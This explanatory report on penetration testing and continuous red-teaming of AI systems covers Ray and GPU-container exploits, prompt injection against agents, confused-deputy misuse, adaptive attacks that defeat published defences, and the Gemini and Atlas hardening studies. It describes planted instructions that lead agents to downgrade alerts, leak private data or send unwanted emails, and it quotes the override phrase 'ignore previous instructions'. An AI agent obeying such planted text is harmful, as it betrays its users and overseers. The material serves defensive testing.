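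Trend Micro considers Chroma generally well hardened, but a contestant in 2026 broke in remotely by combining a number-handling error with a timing error. The attack could open password-protected databases and give access to the machine Chroma runs on. *Breaking AI Inference Systems* (Ventuzelo, 2025), a set of slides by one of the 2025 contestants, lists separate Chroma interfaces for adding data, creating embeddings and running queries. Testers should try all three. The repairs are to require a login, install updates, keep the database on a private network and run it under an account with few permissions.

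Several customers or teams often share one GPU server. Each runs its programs in a container, which is meant to isolate them from the rest of the machine but still uses the host's operating system. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit connects these containers to the GPUs, and a flaw in it can let a program escape from its container onto the host. From there, the program may be able to reach the other users' models and data.

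Childs reported that Wiz escaped in this way at the 2025 contest. Wiz had also disclosed an earlier escape, CVE-2024-0132. Two more attacks on the toolkit succeeded in 2026. Trend Micro points out that an attacker would first need some access to the container. That is an obstacle on a company's private cluster, but on a rented server every customer has it from the start. Updating the toolkit fixes the known flaws. Customers who have no reason to trust each other are safer on separate virtual machines, or on separate physical ones if the data justifies the cost.

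### Ray: when the vendor says it is not a flaw

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work across a cluster of machines. It runs any code users submit, and until late 2025 it had no built-in way to check who they were. Its maintainers consider this safe because they intend Ray for "a strictly-controlled network environment". The public list of vulnerabilities still includes the behaviour as CVE-2023-48022, marked as disputed, and no fixed version exists.

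Attackers have used it repeatedly. In the first known campaign, which became public in March 2024, they stole computing power and exposed sensitive data, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, described a second campaign, which was still under way in November 2025 and may have started in September 2024. The attackers submitted jobs through open dashboards, then used Ray's own scheduler to spread to every machine in a cluster. They mined cryptocurrency and searched for cloud credentials, using only about 60% of the processors to avoid attention.

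Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some were decoys set up by researchers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised, so the number of real victims is unknown. There is clearer evidence that attacks increased. *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (Toyama, 2026) reported that the security company TXOne recorded 45 attempts to exploit the flaw in October 2025, 386 in November and 372 in December. The operators of at least three established botnets (networks of hijacked computers) had added an exploit for it to their tools.

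A penetration tester can check whether an owner's system is exposed by submitting a harmless job from outside the trusted network. If the job runs, the owner has a problem, even if the vendor doesn't call it a vulnerability.

Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025, added an option to require a login token with every request. The option is disabled by default, according to *Token Authentication* in Ray's documentation, so a company could install the update and still accept jobs from anyone who can reach the cluster. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, a post from Ray's developer Anyscale, said instead that users would have to opt out of the requirement.

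*CVE-2025-34351 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), listed this default as a separate vulnerability. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records a later decision that the entry was not valid under the vendor's security model and conflicted with the older entry. A safer default would probably do more good than another warning, because so many users have ignored the advice about network boundaries, though Anyscale is right that a login doesn't replace such a boundary. The company says it is working on a safer default.

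Ray has also had an undisputed flaw. In versions before 2.52.0, if a developer running Ray on a laptop opened a malicious web page in Firefox or Safari, the page could run commands on the machine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026, almost nine months after the fix (Saglam, 2026, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*). Federal civilian agencies had until 20 August to deal with it.

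The fixes are to upgrade Ray, turn on token authentication, and keep the dashboard off any network that doesn't need it. Saglam also recommends looking for old copies of Ray in stored machine images and long-running notebooks, which an upgrade can easily miss.

### What these tests miss

A penetration test of a company's production cluster would probably have missed the laptop flaw, because developers' laptops are often outside the scope. Testers also tend to avoid attacks that might crash a live system, a risk that doesn't concern criminals. Scarfone and colleagues add that testing is less likely than a review of documents and settings to find weaknesses in policy and configuration.

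Time is the most obvious limit. Testers have days or weeks, while an attacker can wait for a new flaw to appear. If a company tests once a year, a flaw that appears on a random date will exist for six months on average before the next test. CISA allowed three days for the Ray update. Annual tests therefore can't replace frequent scans and prompt updates, and a clean report shouldn't reassure anyone about a flaw that became public later.

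Suppliers' systems are another gap in testing. A hospital can authorise an attack on its own application, but not on its cloud provider's GPU hosts or its model supplier's systems. The rules of engagement usually exclude these systems, even though a break-in there could expose the same patient records. The hospital can ask each supplier for its latest test report and check the date, scope and exclusions. If a supplier refuses, the hospital's report should describe that part of the system as untested.

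Some attacks don't require a break-in. A chatbot on fully updated servers may still follow instructions hidden in a document, a customer with a valid account may be able to copy a model by querying it, and poisoned training data can arrive through the normal collection process. The servers, logins and network rules may all work as intended in these cases, so testers who look only for ways into the machines will miss these attacks.

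## Penetration testing through the model's behaviour

Penetration testers usually demonstrate success by gaining access to something they shouldn't, such as an administrator's account or a private file. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a wider criterion for systems that rely on learned models. Under their definition, attackers penetrate a system if they can feasibly make its model behave in a way that violates an operational objective, using only the access the threat model gives them. Attackers can still do this with a stolen password, but they may not need one.

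The main example is an AI assistant in a security operations centre, the team that watches a company's network for intrusions. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up threat reports, recommends a severity for each incident and can update tickets. An attacker sets up a web page that looks like a software update notice but also contains instructions for automated systems to treat related alerts as false positives. The assistant fetches the page while investigating the attacker's own intrusion. If it follows the planted instructions, it may rate a serious incident as minor, so that no analyst looks at it in time. The attacker does this without accessing the assistant's server, its weights or anyone's account.

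The example is hypothetical, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues give no success rates for it. They offer a rule for deciding what counts as a penetration and a procedure for testing it.

### Resources, behaviour and objectives

Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe a system in three layers. Resources include servers, credentials, data, prompts and model weights. Model-governed behaviour is anything the system does that a learned model materially shapes, such as a summary, a ranking or a tool call. Operational objectives are the outcomes or limits the system must preserve even under attack. For the security assistant, the objective is that no serious incident is downgraded, closed or kept from analysts without enough evidence and an analyst's agreement.

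An attacker usually has to take control of a resource to change what ordinary software does. With a learned model, an attacker can also change the behaviour without compromising any resource, through the web pages, log entries and images that the system is supposed to accept.

To call a failure a penetration, the tester must state what access the attacker has, show a feasible path from that access to the model, record the resulting behaviour and identify the objective it violated. If the threat model only lets the attacker publish web pages, a tester who edits the assistant's system prompt has not demonstrated a penetration. Nor is it a penetration if a summary contains a clumsy sentence, or if an analyst dislikes a severity rating that the escalation policy allows. In Harguess and Ward's example, a hostile input cuts a classifier's accuracy by 10%. This is a penetration if the remaining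 accuracy is below the minimum that the owner set as an objective.

### Testing the security assistant

The testers write down the objective first, because once they have seen the results they can make almost any odd output look like a breach. They then work out which of the assistant's outputs could affect the objective. If analysts rely on the assistant's summaries, a misleading summary matters as much as a changed ticket.

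Next, the testers list the places where an outsider could put text in front of the model. There are many in a security centre, since its tools routinely collect file names, email headers and web addresses that attackers chose. The testers also decide in advance what will count as failure, such as a rating below the threshold for escalation or a summary that leaves out evidence of the intrusion.

The testers first run a known alert without any planted text, to confirm that the assistant rates it as serious. They then add the text and run the same alert again, repeating the test many times because the model's answers vary. Finally, they report the whole chain from the attacker's action to the violated objective.

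The rules of engagement need to cover this work explicitly. Permission to attack a list of servers doesn't make clear whether testers may plant documents, create fake tickets or trigger tool calls.

If the planted text repeatedly causes a violation, the testers have confirmed a penetration. If it works only under certain settings, such as with web lookup on, the finding is conditional. Sometimes the text changes the assistant's behaviour without violating any objective, which Allahbakhsh and colleagues call a behavioural susceptibility. Failures that don't involve a feasible attacker may be better handled by the people responsible for model quality. If no attack works, the testers can conclude only that these scenarios failed under the stated assumptions.

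### The agent as a confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the problem using an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one to use.

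An AI agent with tools can be misused in the same way. The security assistant has permission to update tickets and the attacker doesn't, so the attacker gets the assistant to update them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

The attacker can also be a logged-in user. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent to list everyone's salaries. The agent has access, and it answers. The fix is to run each query with the permissions of the person asking. A tester should therefore sign in as a junior employee and ask for restricted data, as well as plant text as an outsider.

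Hardy's compiler was easier to fix than a language model. Tymshare first added a way for a program to choose which authority it was using. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant access to it. A user without access to the billing file could not pass the compiler a capability for it.

Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no comparable fix exists inside an LLM. An LLM only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, so he calls it "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a confused model can do. In August 2026, Coker reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that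 OWASP still ranked prompt injection first among risks to LLM applications.

### Repairs outside the model

The most dependable fix is to give the agent fewer permissions. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The security assistant has to read text that attackers wrote, so under this rule it could not lower a severity rating. The company might still let it raise one. An attacker could then flood the analysts with false alarms, which is a real problem, but the analysts can see that, unlike an alert that the assistant suppressed.

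*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking an agent's permissions at every tool call. A valid credential isn't enough to pass the check, which should also establish whose authority the agent is using, for what task, and whether the text that prompted the call was allowed to trigger it. The paper reviews 89 sources and finds that this kind of enforcement is still one of the main unsolved problems.

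Developers can also isolate untrusted text by having a model with no tools read the web page and pass a summary to a second model, which can act. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) points out that the confused deputy can reappear here, because the summary may carry the attacker's instructions to the second model. Restricting the first model's output to fixed fields, such as a date or one of four severity codes, is safer because planted text then can't trigger an unrelated action, like emailing out a customer list. But it can still make the first model return the wrong severity code, which is all this attacker wants. The company can guard against that by comparing the code with alert fields that an outsider can't write to.

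Filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" add little protection, because an attacker can always reword the phrases. David C notes that marking untrusted text as data makes injection harder but does not stop it.

A third repair is to ask a person before the agent does anything serious. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that the request describe the actual effect instead of just asking "continue?" The assistant's request might read "Close incident 4127, which the detection rules rated high". Even then, an analyst who sees only the assistant's misleading summary will probably approve. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore treat human review as a control that can fail, and consider it stronger when the reviewer has independent evidence and time to question the recommendation. Testers can measure how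 often review fails by giving analysts staged incidents and counting the wrong closures they approve.

### When an attack works only sometimes

Suppose the security assistant rates a serious alert correctly in all 40 runs without planted text but downgrades it in 12 of 40 runs with the text. The attack's estimated success rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 45%. The clean runs are consistent with an error rate of at most about 7% without the planted text, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

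If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker succeeds at least once in *k* independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At a 30% success rate, an attacker who can trigger five alerts therefore has an 83% chance of getting at least one past the assistant.

OpenAI's (2026) safety bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting problems, but an attack that hijacks a user's agent must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. The attack on the assistant would not meet that requirement. Such a high threshold is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but it is a poor measure of danger where attackers can try repeatedly.

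If a test produces no successes in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate *p* is about 3/*n*. This comes from setting the chance of *n* straight failures, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for *p*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 0 successes in 300 trials is still compatible with a success rate of about 1%.

| Trials, all failures | Highest plausible success rate (95% bound) | Attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
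|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The number of trials should therefore depend on how many attempts an attacker could make. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, testers would need about 5,840 failed attacks in a row. Running that many trials is practical for a script that sends text to a chatbot, but not if each trial takes an analyst ten minutes.

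Retests after a repair need the same care. If the fix for the assistant did nothing, a single rerun would still come out clean 70% of the time. Ten clean reruns would happen by luck only about 3% of the time, so they would be good evidence that something had changed. They would not show that the problem was gone, since the remaining success rate could be as high as 26%.

### Where independence fails

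All of these calculations assume that trials are independent, but often they aren't. If the software always picks the most likely next word, repeated runs of one prompt are nearly identical, and the tester learns little more from 300 runs than from one.

Wording causes a similar problem. If one planted message in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do, an attacker who picks one at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while one who picks a new message at random each time has a 63% chance. A tester who ran a single message 300 times would most likely see no successes and wrongly conclude that the danger was below 1%. It is better to vary the wording, the alert and the place where the text appears, and to report the results for each variation separately.

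Attackers who adapt between attempts may do better than the formula predicts, but their failures can also expose them. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and may trigger some while doing so.

Scoring mistakes can also distort the rate. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026), a framework for automated security tests, used a language model to judge whether attacks had succeeded, and the model was right 92% of the time. If a judge wrongly flagged 8% of harmless answers, 300 runs of an attack that never works would produce about 24 false successes. Testers of the security assistant can mostly avoid this problem by checking the severity recorded on the final ticket.

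### Reporting a probabilistic finding

Allahbakhsh and colleagues advise against writing that "the model was fooled", which is too vague for anyone to reproduce or repair. A report on the imagined test of the assistant could contain the following:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider who can publish a web page; no account and no access to the company's servers |
| Objective | No serious incident gets downgraded without an analyst's agreement |
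| Path | The assistant fetches the page while investigating an alert that contains its address |
| Materials | Full text of the page, the alert and every other document the assistant retrieved |
| Configuration | Model version, system prompt, sampling settings, memory and tool permissions |
| Failure criterion | Final ticket rated below the escalation threshold; fixed before the first run |
| Baseline | 0 downgrades in 40 runs without the planted text |
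| Result | 12 downgrades in 40 runs with it (30%; 95% interval 18% to 45%) |
| Limits | One wording and one alert, so the rate may not apply to others |
| Consequence | Analysts may miss an active intrusion |
| Repair and retest | Remove permission to lower ratings, then repeat both sets of runs |

The testers should keep the transcripts and tool logs of every run, including failures. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether they ran 40 trials or ran 400 and reported the best 40. They should also record the model version, because a supplier may replace a hosted model, and a later team that gets a different result needs to know whether it tested the same one.

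An attack's severity depends on both how often it succeeds and how much damage it does. An attack that works 2% of the time may be unacceptable against an agent that can move money. One that works half the time may matter little if a later check always catches it.

### Ordinary error or penetration?

Models make mistakes even when nobody attacks them, and counting every mistake as a penetration would make the important findings hard to pick out. Companies already face this problem when they decide which bug reports to accept. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors. Only 18% mentioned AI-specific risks in their policies, so the acceptance rates for those risks describe a minority of the industry. The rates were 71% for prompt injection, 27% for jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules) and 17% for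 hallucinations.

Microsoft and Google both distinguish prompt injections by their consequences. In late 2024, Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems rated a prompt injection critical if it let an attacker take another user's data without that user doing anything. If it only manipulated the model's output, Microsoft called it a "content-related issue" and assessed it separately. Google left prompt injections and jailbreaks out of the scope of its 2025 reward programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But OODA Loop reported that "rogue actions" topped Google's list of AI bugs, and its example was a prompt injection with effects outside the chat, in which a poisoned calendar event could open smart shutters and turn off the lights.

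The definition from Allahbakhsh and colleagues also covers output that does harm only by misleading a person. Suppose the security assistant can't edit tickets, but an attacker gets it to write a false summary that persuades an analyst to ignore an intrusion. A classification like Microsoft's could treat this as a content issue. The wider definition works better here, because the company uses the assistant to help catch intrusions and the attacker has made it do the opposite.

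The requirement for an attacker excludes most ordinary errors, but some are harder to classify. For example, an assistant might overlook evidence whenever a log is in a rare language, even though nobody planted this flaw. An attacker who discovers it can write in that language on purpose and so choose when the mistake happens. It is then reasonable to count the mistake as a penetration if it violates the objective.

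The choice of objective is a weaker point. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that objectives are partly value judgements, and that researchers have yet to work out how to specify them or how much evidence is enough. If an owner writes "summaries must be accurate", every error a tester induces counts as a penetration. An owner can also get a clean report by writing objectives so narrow that nothing violates them, much as a lax limit on idle accounts can pass a formal assessment. Somebody other than the system's supplier should review the objectives before testing starts, and readers of the report should check them before reading the result.

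A vendor may not accept even a well-documented finding as a vulnerability. In 2025 the security company Tenable reported a prompt injection through a file name in GitHub's coding assistant. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the vendor replied that this was not a security issue because a feature called Workspace Trust should mitigate it. Ray's maintainers made a similar argument about trusted networks. A company that uses the assistant can treat the finding as conditional on settings and test whether the attack works with those its staff use.

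## Continuous red-teaming

The term "red team" comes from war games. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in 1812 in which blue pieces represented its own troops and red pieces the enemy. The US National Security Agency pioneered red teams for classified computer systems in the 1980s. Few AI researchers knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. People in the field still disagree about what the term should mean.

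Sinha and colleagues want AI red-teaming to become a specialised form of cyber red-teaming. Their best argument is that security teams already have rules of engagement, procedures for disclosing flaws and shared tools, while AI red teams are short of all three. They also argue that learned models are not a special case just because many of their flaws have no patch, since ordinary security has such flaws too. Nobody can fully patch Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, so defenders block the exploits they know about and make others harder to carry out.

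Majumdar and colleagues think this kind of testing starts too late. They see red-teaming as a critical examination of a whole organisation and its assumptions, from the decision to build a system until its retirement, involving lawyers, managers and subject experts as well as engineers. The earlier example of the security assistant supports their view. A red team at the design stage could have asked whether the assistant needed permission to lower severity ratings. If it didn't, removing that permission would have prevented the attack without any testing. However, such a review is hard to repeat every time someone edits a prompt.

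A third group doubts that the term "red-teaming" means much. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed industry cases and research papers to see what people did under that name, and concluded that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A developer can choose the testers, the time allowed and the definition of failure, then announce that it has red-teamed its model. Outsiders can't tell whether the testing was brief and superficial or a serious attack. Majumdar and colleagues partly agree, calling red-teaming performative if nobody fixes the problems it finds.

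These views are more compatible than they sound. Anusha Sinha and Michael Feffer worked on both the paper that favours the cyber approach and the one that warns of security theatre. Written rules of engagement would also address much of the complaint about missing standards. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's testers acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current practice and describe their work as imitating real attacks on whole systems. Continuous red-teaming needs this narrower meaning because a team can automate attacks on a defined system, but not arguments about whether to build it.

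### The automated loop

Google's testers found their first successful prompt injections against Gemini by hand. They soon gave up on relying on this, because the model's answers varied from run to run and new versions arrived too quickly, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. Automated red-teaming replaces most of the manual work with a loop:

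1. An attacker model proposes an attack, such as some text to plant in an email.
2. The target processes the text and responds.
3. A judge scores the response.
4. The attacker model uses the score to propose a better attack.

The loop runs until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out that very different methods share this structure. A search method keeps the most promising attacks and has a language model vary them. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker model's weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely. Human testers go through the same steps in their heads.

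An attack is adaptive if the attacker adjusts it to the particular defence. A static test replays a fixed list of attacks, which takes less effort and is easier to repeat.

The attacker needs a score that shows which failed attempts came closer to working. Stealing data through a tool call either works or doesn't, so if only success counted, most early attempts would score zero. In one of Google's methods, the testers instead scored each attempt by how close the model's response was to the one they wanted, which gave partial credit for near misses.

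### When the judge is wrong

A simple program can judge whether an attack succeeded if success leaves a clear trace. In Google's tests, an attack counted as successful only if Gemini made the right tool call with the private data in it. A written description of the call did not count. Harmful advice leaves no such trace, so another language model usually judges it.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) treats red-teaming results as a classification problem with two kinds of error, false alarms and missed successes. Suppose the true attack success rate is *p*, and the judge catches a share *r* of real successes and flags a share *f* of failed attacks as successes. The measured rate is then *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

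The judge's mistakes matter most for well-defended systems. With a judge that catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones, a true success rate of 60% is measured as 56%, which is close enough for most purposes. But a true rate of 1% is measured as almost 6%, and only about one in seven of the flagged attacks is real. A repair that cut the true rate from 10% to 1% would appear to cut it only from 13.5% to 6%.

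Testers can estimate *r* and *f* by labelling a sample by hand, then solve for *p*. This works badly when *p* is low. If the judge's false alarm rate in the example were 4% instead of 5%, the corrected estimate would be 2.2% instead of 1%. It is safer to have a person read every flagged transcript and a sample of the others to look for missed successes.

An adaptive attacker makes the problem worse because it can learn to fool the judge instead of the target. Nasr and colleagues warn that safety classifiers are vulnerable to this, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

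### One competition, three success rates

Even with a perfect judge, the success rate depends on what the testers count. One example is the competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025, the largest public test of AI agents up to that time. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by trying to make anonymous agents break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results.

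Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The published overall rate is 12.7% because the organisers divided successes by user sessions instead of attempts. If one successful attack is enough for a model to fail a task, the rate is 100%, since contestants broke every model on every kind of task. All three rates are correct. A company worried about a casual attacker might care about the 3.4% rate, while one that expects thousands of attackers should look at the 100% rate.

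Automated judges scored the entries first, and contestants could appeal to human experts. The appeals probably corrected only mistaken rejections, which could cost contestants prize money. Contestants had no reason to appeal when a judge mistakenly counted a failed attempt as a success.

Indirect attacks, planted in material the agent read, succeeded far more often than direct attacks through the chat, so a vendor that tested only the chat would have missed most of the risk. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, such as a tool call the agent should have refused, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

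The organisers then picked 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some from outside the competition. A single attempt broke a model on 20% to 60% of the tasks, and ten attempts broke most models on close to 100%. Attacks that had worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. So a newly published attack on one model is a good reason to test others, especially those from the same developer.

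Rates from different attack sets are even harder to compare. Srivastava and colleagues say that attacks unrelated to banking, for example, could give a misleading score for a banking chatbot. Nasr and colleagues caution against ranking the defences they tested, because they used different benchmarks for different defences. Google reports the success rate of the best attack each method found. That makes sense if an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people, but the figure is higher than an average over all the attacks.

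A fair comparison of two systems would use the same goals, number of attempts and judge. It would also give an adaptive attacker the same budget against each system, though the attack texts will differ because the attacker tailors them to each system.

### What makes it continuous

A schedule alone is not enough. The team should also test whenever something changes that could affect the result. For the security assistant, the plan might look like this:

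| Event | What the team runs |
|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new model version | Every saved attack, then a fresh adaptive search |
| A developer edits the system prompt | Every saved attack |
| The assistant gets a new tool | Saved attacks, plus new ones aimed at misusing that tool |
| Someone publishes a new kind of attack | A version adapted to the assistant |
| No known change | A sample of saved attacks every night, in case the supplier has changed something without notice |

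The team reruns the saved attacks as regression tests to check that the flaws they once exploited have not returned.

Random variation can cause false alarms in these tests. Suppose an attack normally succeeds 2% of the time and the team tries it 200 times a night, which should produce about four successes. If eight or more successes set off an alarm, the chance of a false alarm is about 5% on any night. With ten kinds of attack, there will be at least one false alarm on about 40% of nights, and people will soon start to ignore the alarms. It is better to rerun the suspicious attack automatically with fresh trials before alerting anyone.

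The next step is triage, in which someone checks that the finding is real, judges how serious it is and gives it to a person who can fix it. An automated attacker may produce hundreds of rewordings of one attack, so triage also involves grouping duplicates. Sinha and colleagues advise recording an unpatchable flaw as a class of vulnerability, with each specific exploit listed under it. Otherwise a team may mark "prompt injection through email" as fixed after blocking a single message.

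The team then repairs the flaw, preferably outside the model, reruns the original attack, and tests the repaired system with the adaptive attacker. It should also check that the assistant still does its job, because a model that refuses everything would pass every attack test. Finally, the team adds the successful attack to the regression set.

### People, bounties and tools

Human testers still find attacks that automated ones miss. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 people took part in an online competition. On a selected set of scenarios, they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Because this compares hundreds of people with one algorithm, it doesn't show that a single hired tester would beat the search.

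People also bring knowledge of places and languages. Majumdar and colleagues note that most AI testing is still in English. According to *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026), Microsoft has started an External Red Team Alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts.

Bug bounties attract many more testers and pay only for results. But the company sets the criteria for a valid finding, such as OpenAI's requirement that an attack work at least half the time, and it has little idea how many people tried and failed. A bounty programme that receives few reports is therefore weak evidence of security. Disputes are common enough that a company needs good records. SecurityWeek reported one case in which a researcher presented what looked like harmful output from Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of it came from other sources and that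 the rest was general information that was already public. Logs could show which output came from Fable 5, but deciding whether that output was harmful requires a definition of harm that both sides accepted beforehand.

Several free tools automate parts of red-teaming. NVIDIA's garak, the closest to a vulnerability scanner, sends a library of known attacks to a model and runs detectors on the answers. It is convenient for a first look and for regression tests. Microsoft's PyRIT provides components for rewriting prompts, holding long conversations and scoring answers. Testers can combine these into an adaptive loop, but they have to design it themselves. Promptfoo generates attacks from a description of the application and can run each time a developer changes the code, which makes it the easiest of the three to use for continuous testing of a chatbot or agent.

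A clean result from any of these tools depends on the attacks used and the judge that scored the responses. Running garak with its default library is a static test, even if a team repeats it often.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published on 20 October 2026, divides an engagement into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It covers models, applications and agents, including those that handle images or sound.

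During planning, the testers would set the objective and rules for testing the security assistant. During reconnaissance, they would find out which model and tools it uses, and during mapping they would list every place where outside text can enter. They would then try their attacks in the exploitation phase. Persistence matters more for an agent than for a simple chatbot, because planted text may remain in the agent's memory and affect later sessions. The impact assessment would establish whether the attacks could cause an analyst to miss an intrusion. After the report and the repairs, a continuous programme would return to exploitation.

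Scarfone and colleagues' four-phase penetration test ended with the report. Making remediation a separate phase is a sensible change, and it partly answers the criticism that red-teaming is security theatre.

### Google's tests of Gemini

Google's programme is one of the best documented. In each simulated case, a user asked Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation that contained the attacker's text. The earlier conversation contained invented private data, such as a passport number. The attack succeeded if Gemini sent this data to the attacker.

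The attacker could not see the conversation in advance, so one text had to work on many users. For each scenario, Shi and colleagues created 2,000 prompts, developed attacks on some of them and measured success on others. In every scenario, at least one of their three methods succeeded on more than 70% of test cases against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences. Developing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

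Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful attacks, each paired with a response in which the model continued the user's task. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool, to test whether the training would also protect a tool it didn't cover. The attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42% across the six combinations of tool and attack method that Shi and colleagues compared.

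The same data show that a static test can badly overstate an improvement in security. When the testers replayed attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. But when they let an attacker adapt to Gemini 2.5, its best attack succeeded 94.6% of the time with the calendar tool. The same method reached only 53.6% with the email tool. The 18% and 94.6% figures are not strictly comparable, since the first is an average over many old attacks and the second is the best attack in one scenario, but the replay alone would still have given far too favorable a result.

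A second layer of defence helped much more. The testers added a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. This cut the calendar attack's success rate to 6.2%, lower than either the training or the warning achieved separately. However, the warning could also block sharing that the user wants, such as giving a passport number to a travel agent. The testers left out the other safeguards in Google's products, so the rates don't apply to Gemini as customers use it.

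Adaptive attacks, which are developed against the defended model, are sometimes weaker than attacks developed against the undefended one. This was true for 8 of 24 combinations of attack and defence on Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the attacker confusing feedback without making the model much safer. Testers should therefore run both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate.

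### Twelve defences, and the attacks that beat them

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took this approach further by attacking twelve published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
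|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Adds markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 2% | 96% |

Separate filters that try to detect attacks did little better. The automated search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs the model twice, with and without the user's request, and compares its actions. The search got past MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time once the testers gave the attacker a full description, so keeping the design secret helped only a little.

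Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken, but did not try to measure how much work it would take. They chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They accept that filters are still useful, since one that fails against a determined expert may stop a less determined attacker. But a company can't cite a near-zero attack success rate on a public list of attacks as evidence that it can withstand someone who has studied its defences.

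### Attackers trained for the job

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained, rather than just prompted, to hijack its browser agent, which reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for attacks that work.

The attacker model can try an attack in a simulator before settling on it. The simulator returns the full reasoning and actions the browser agent would have produced, and the attacker revises the attack and tries again. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over real attackers.

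In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. According to OpenAI, the attacker model found strategies that neither its human testers nor outside reports had identified, some of which took dozens of steps. The company trained a new version of the agent against these attacks, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and sent the update to all Atlas users.

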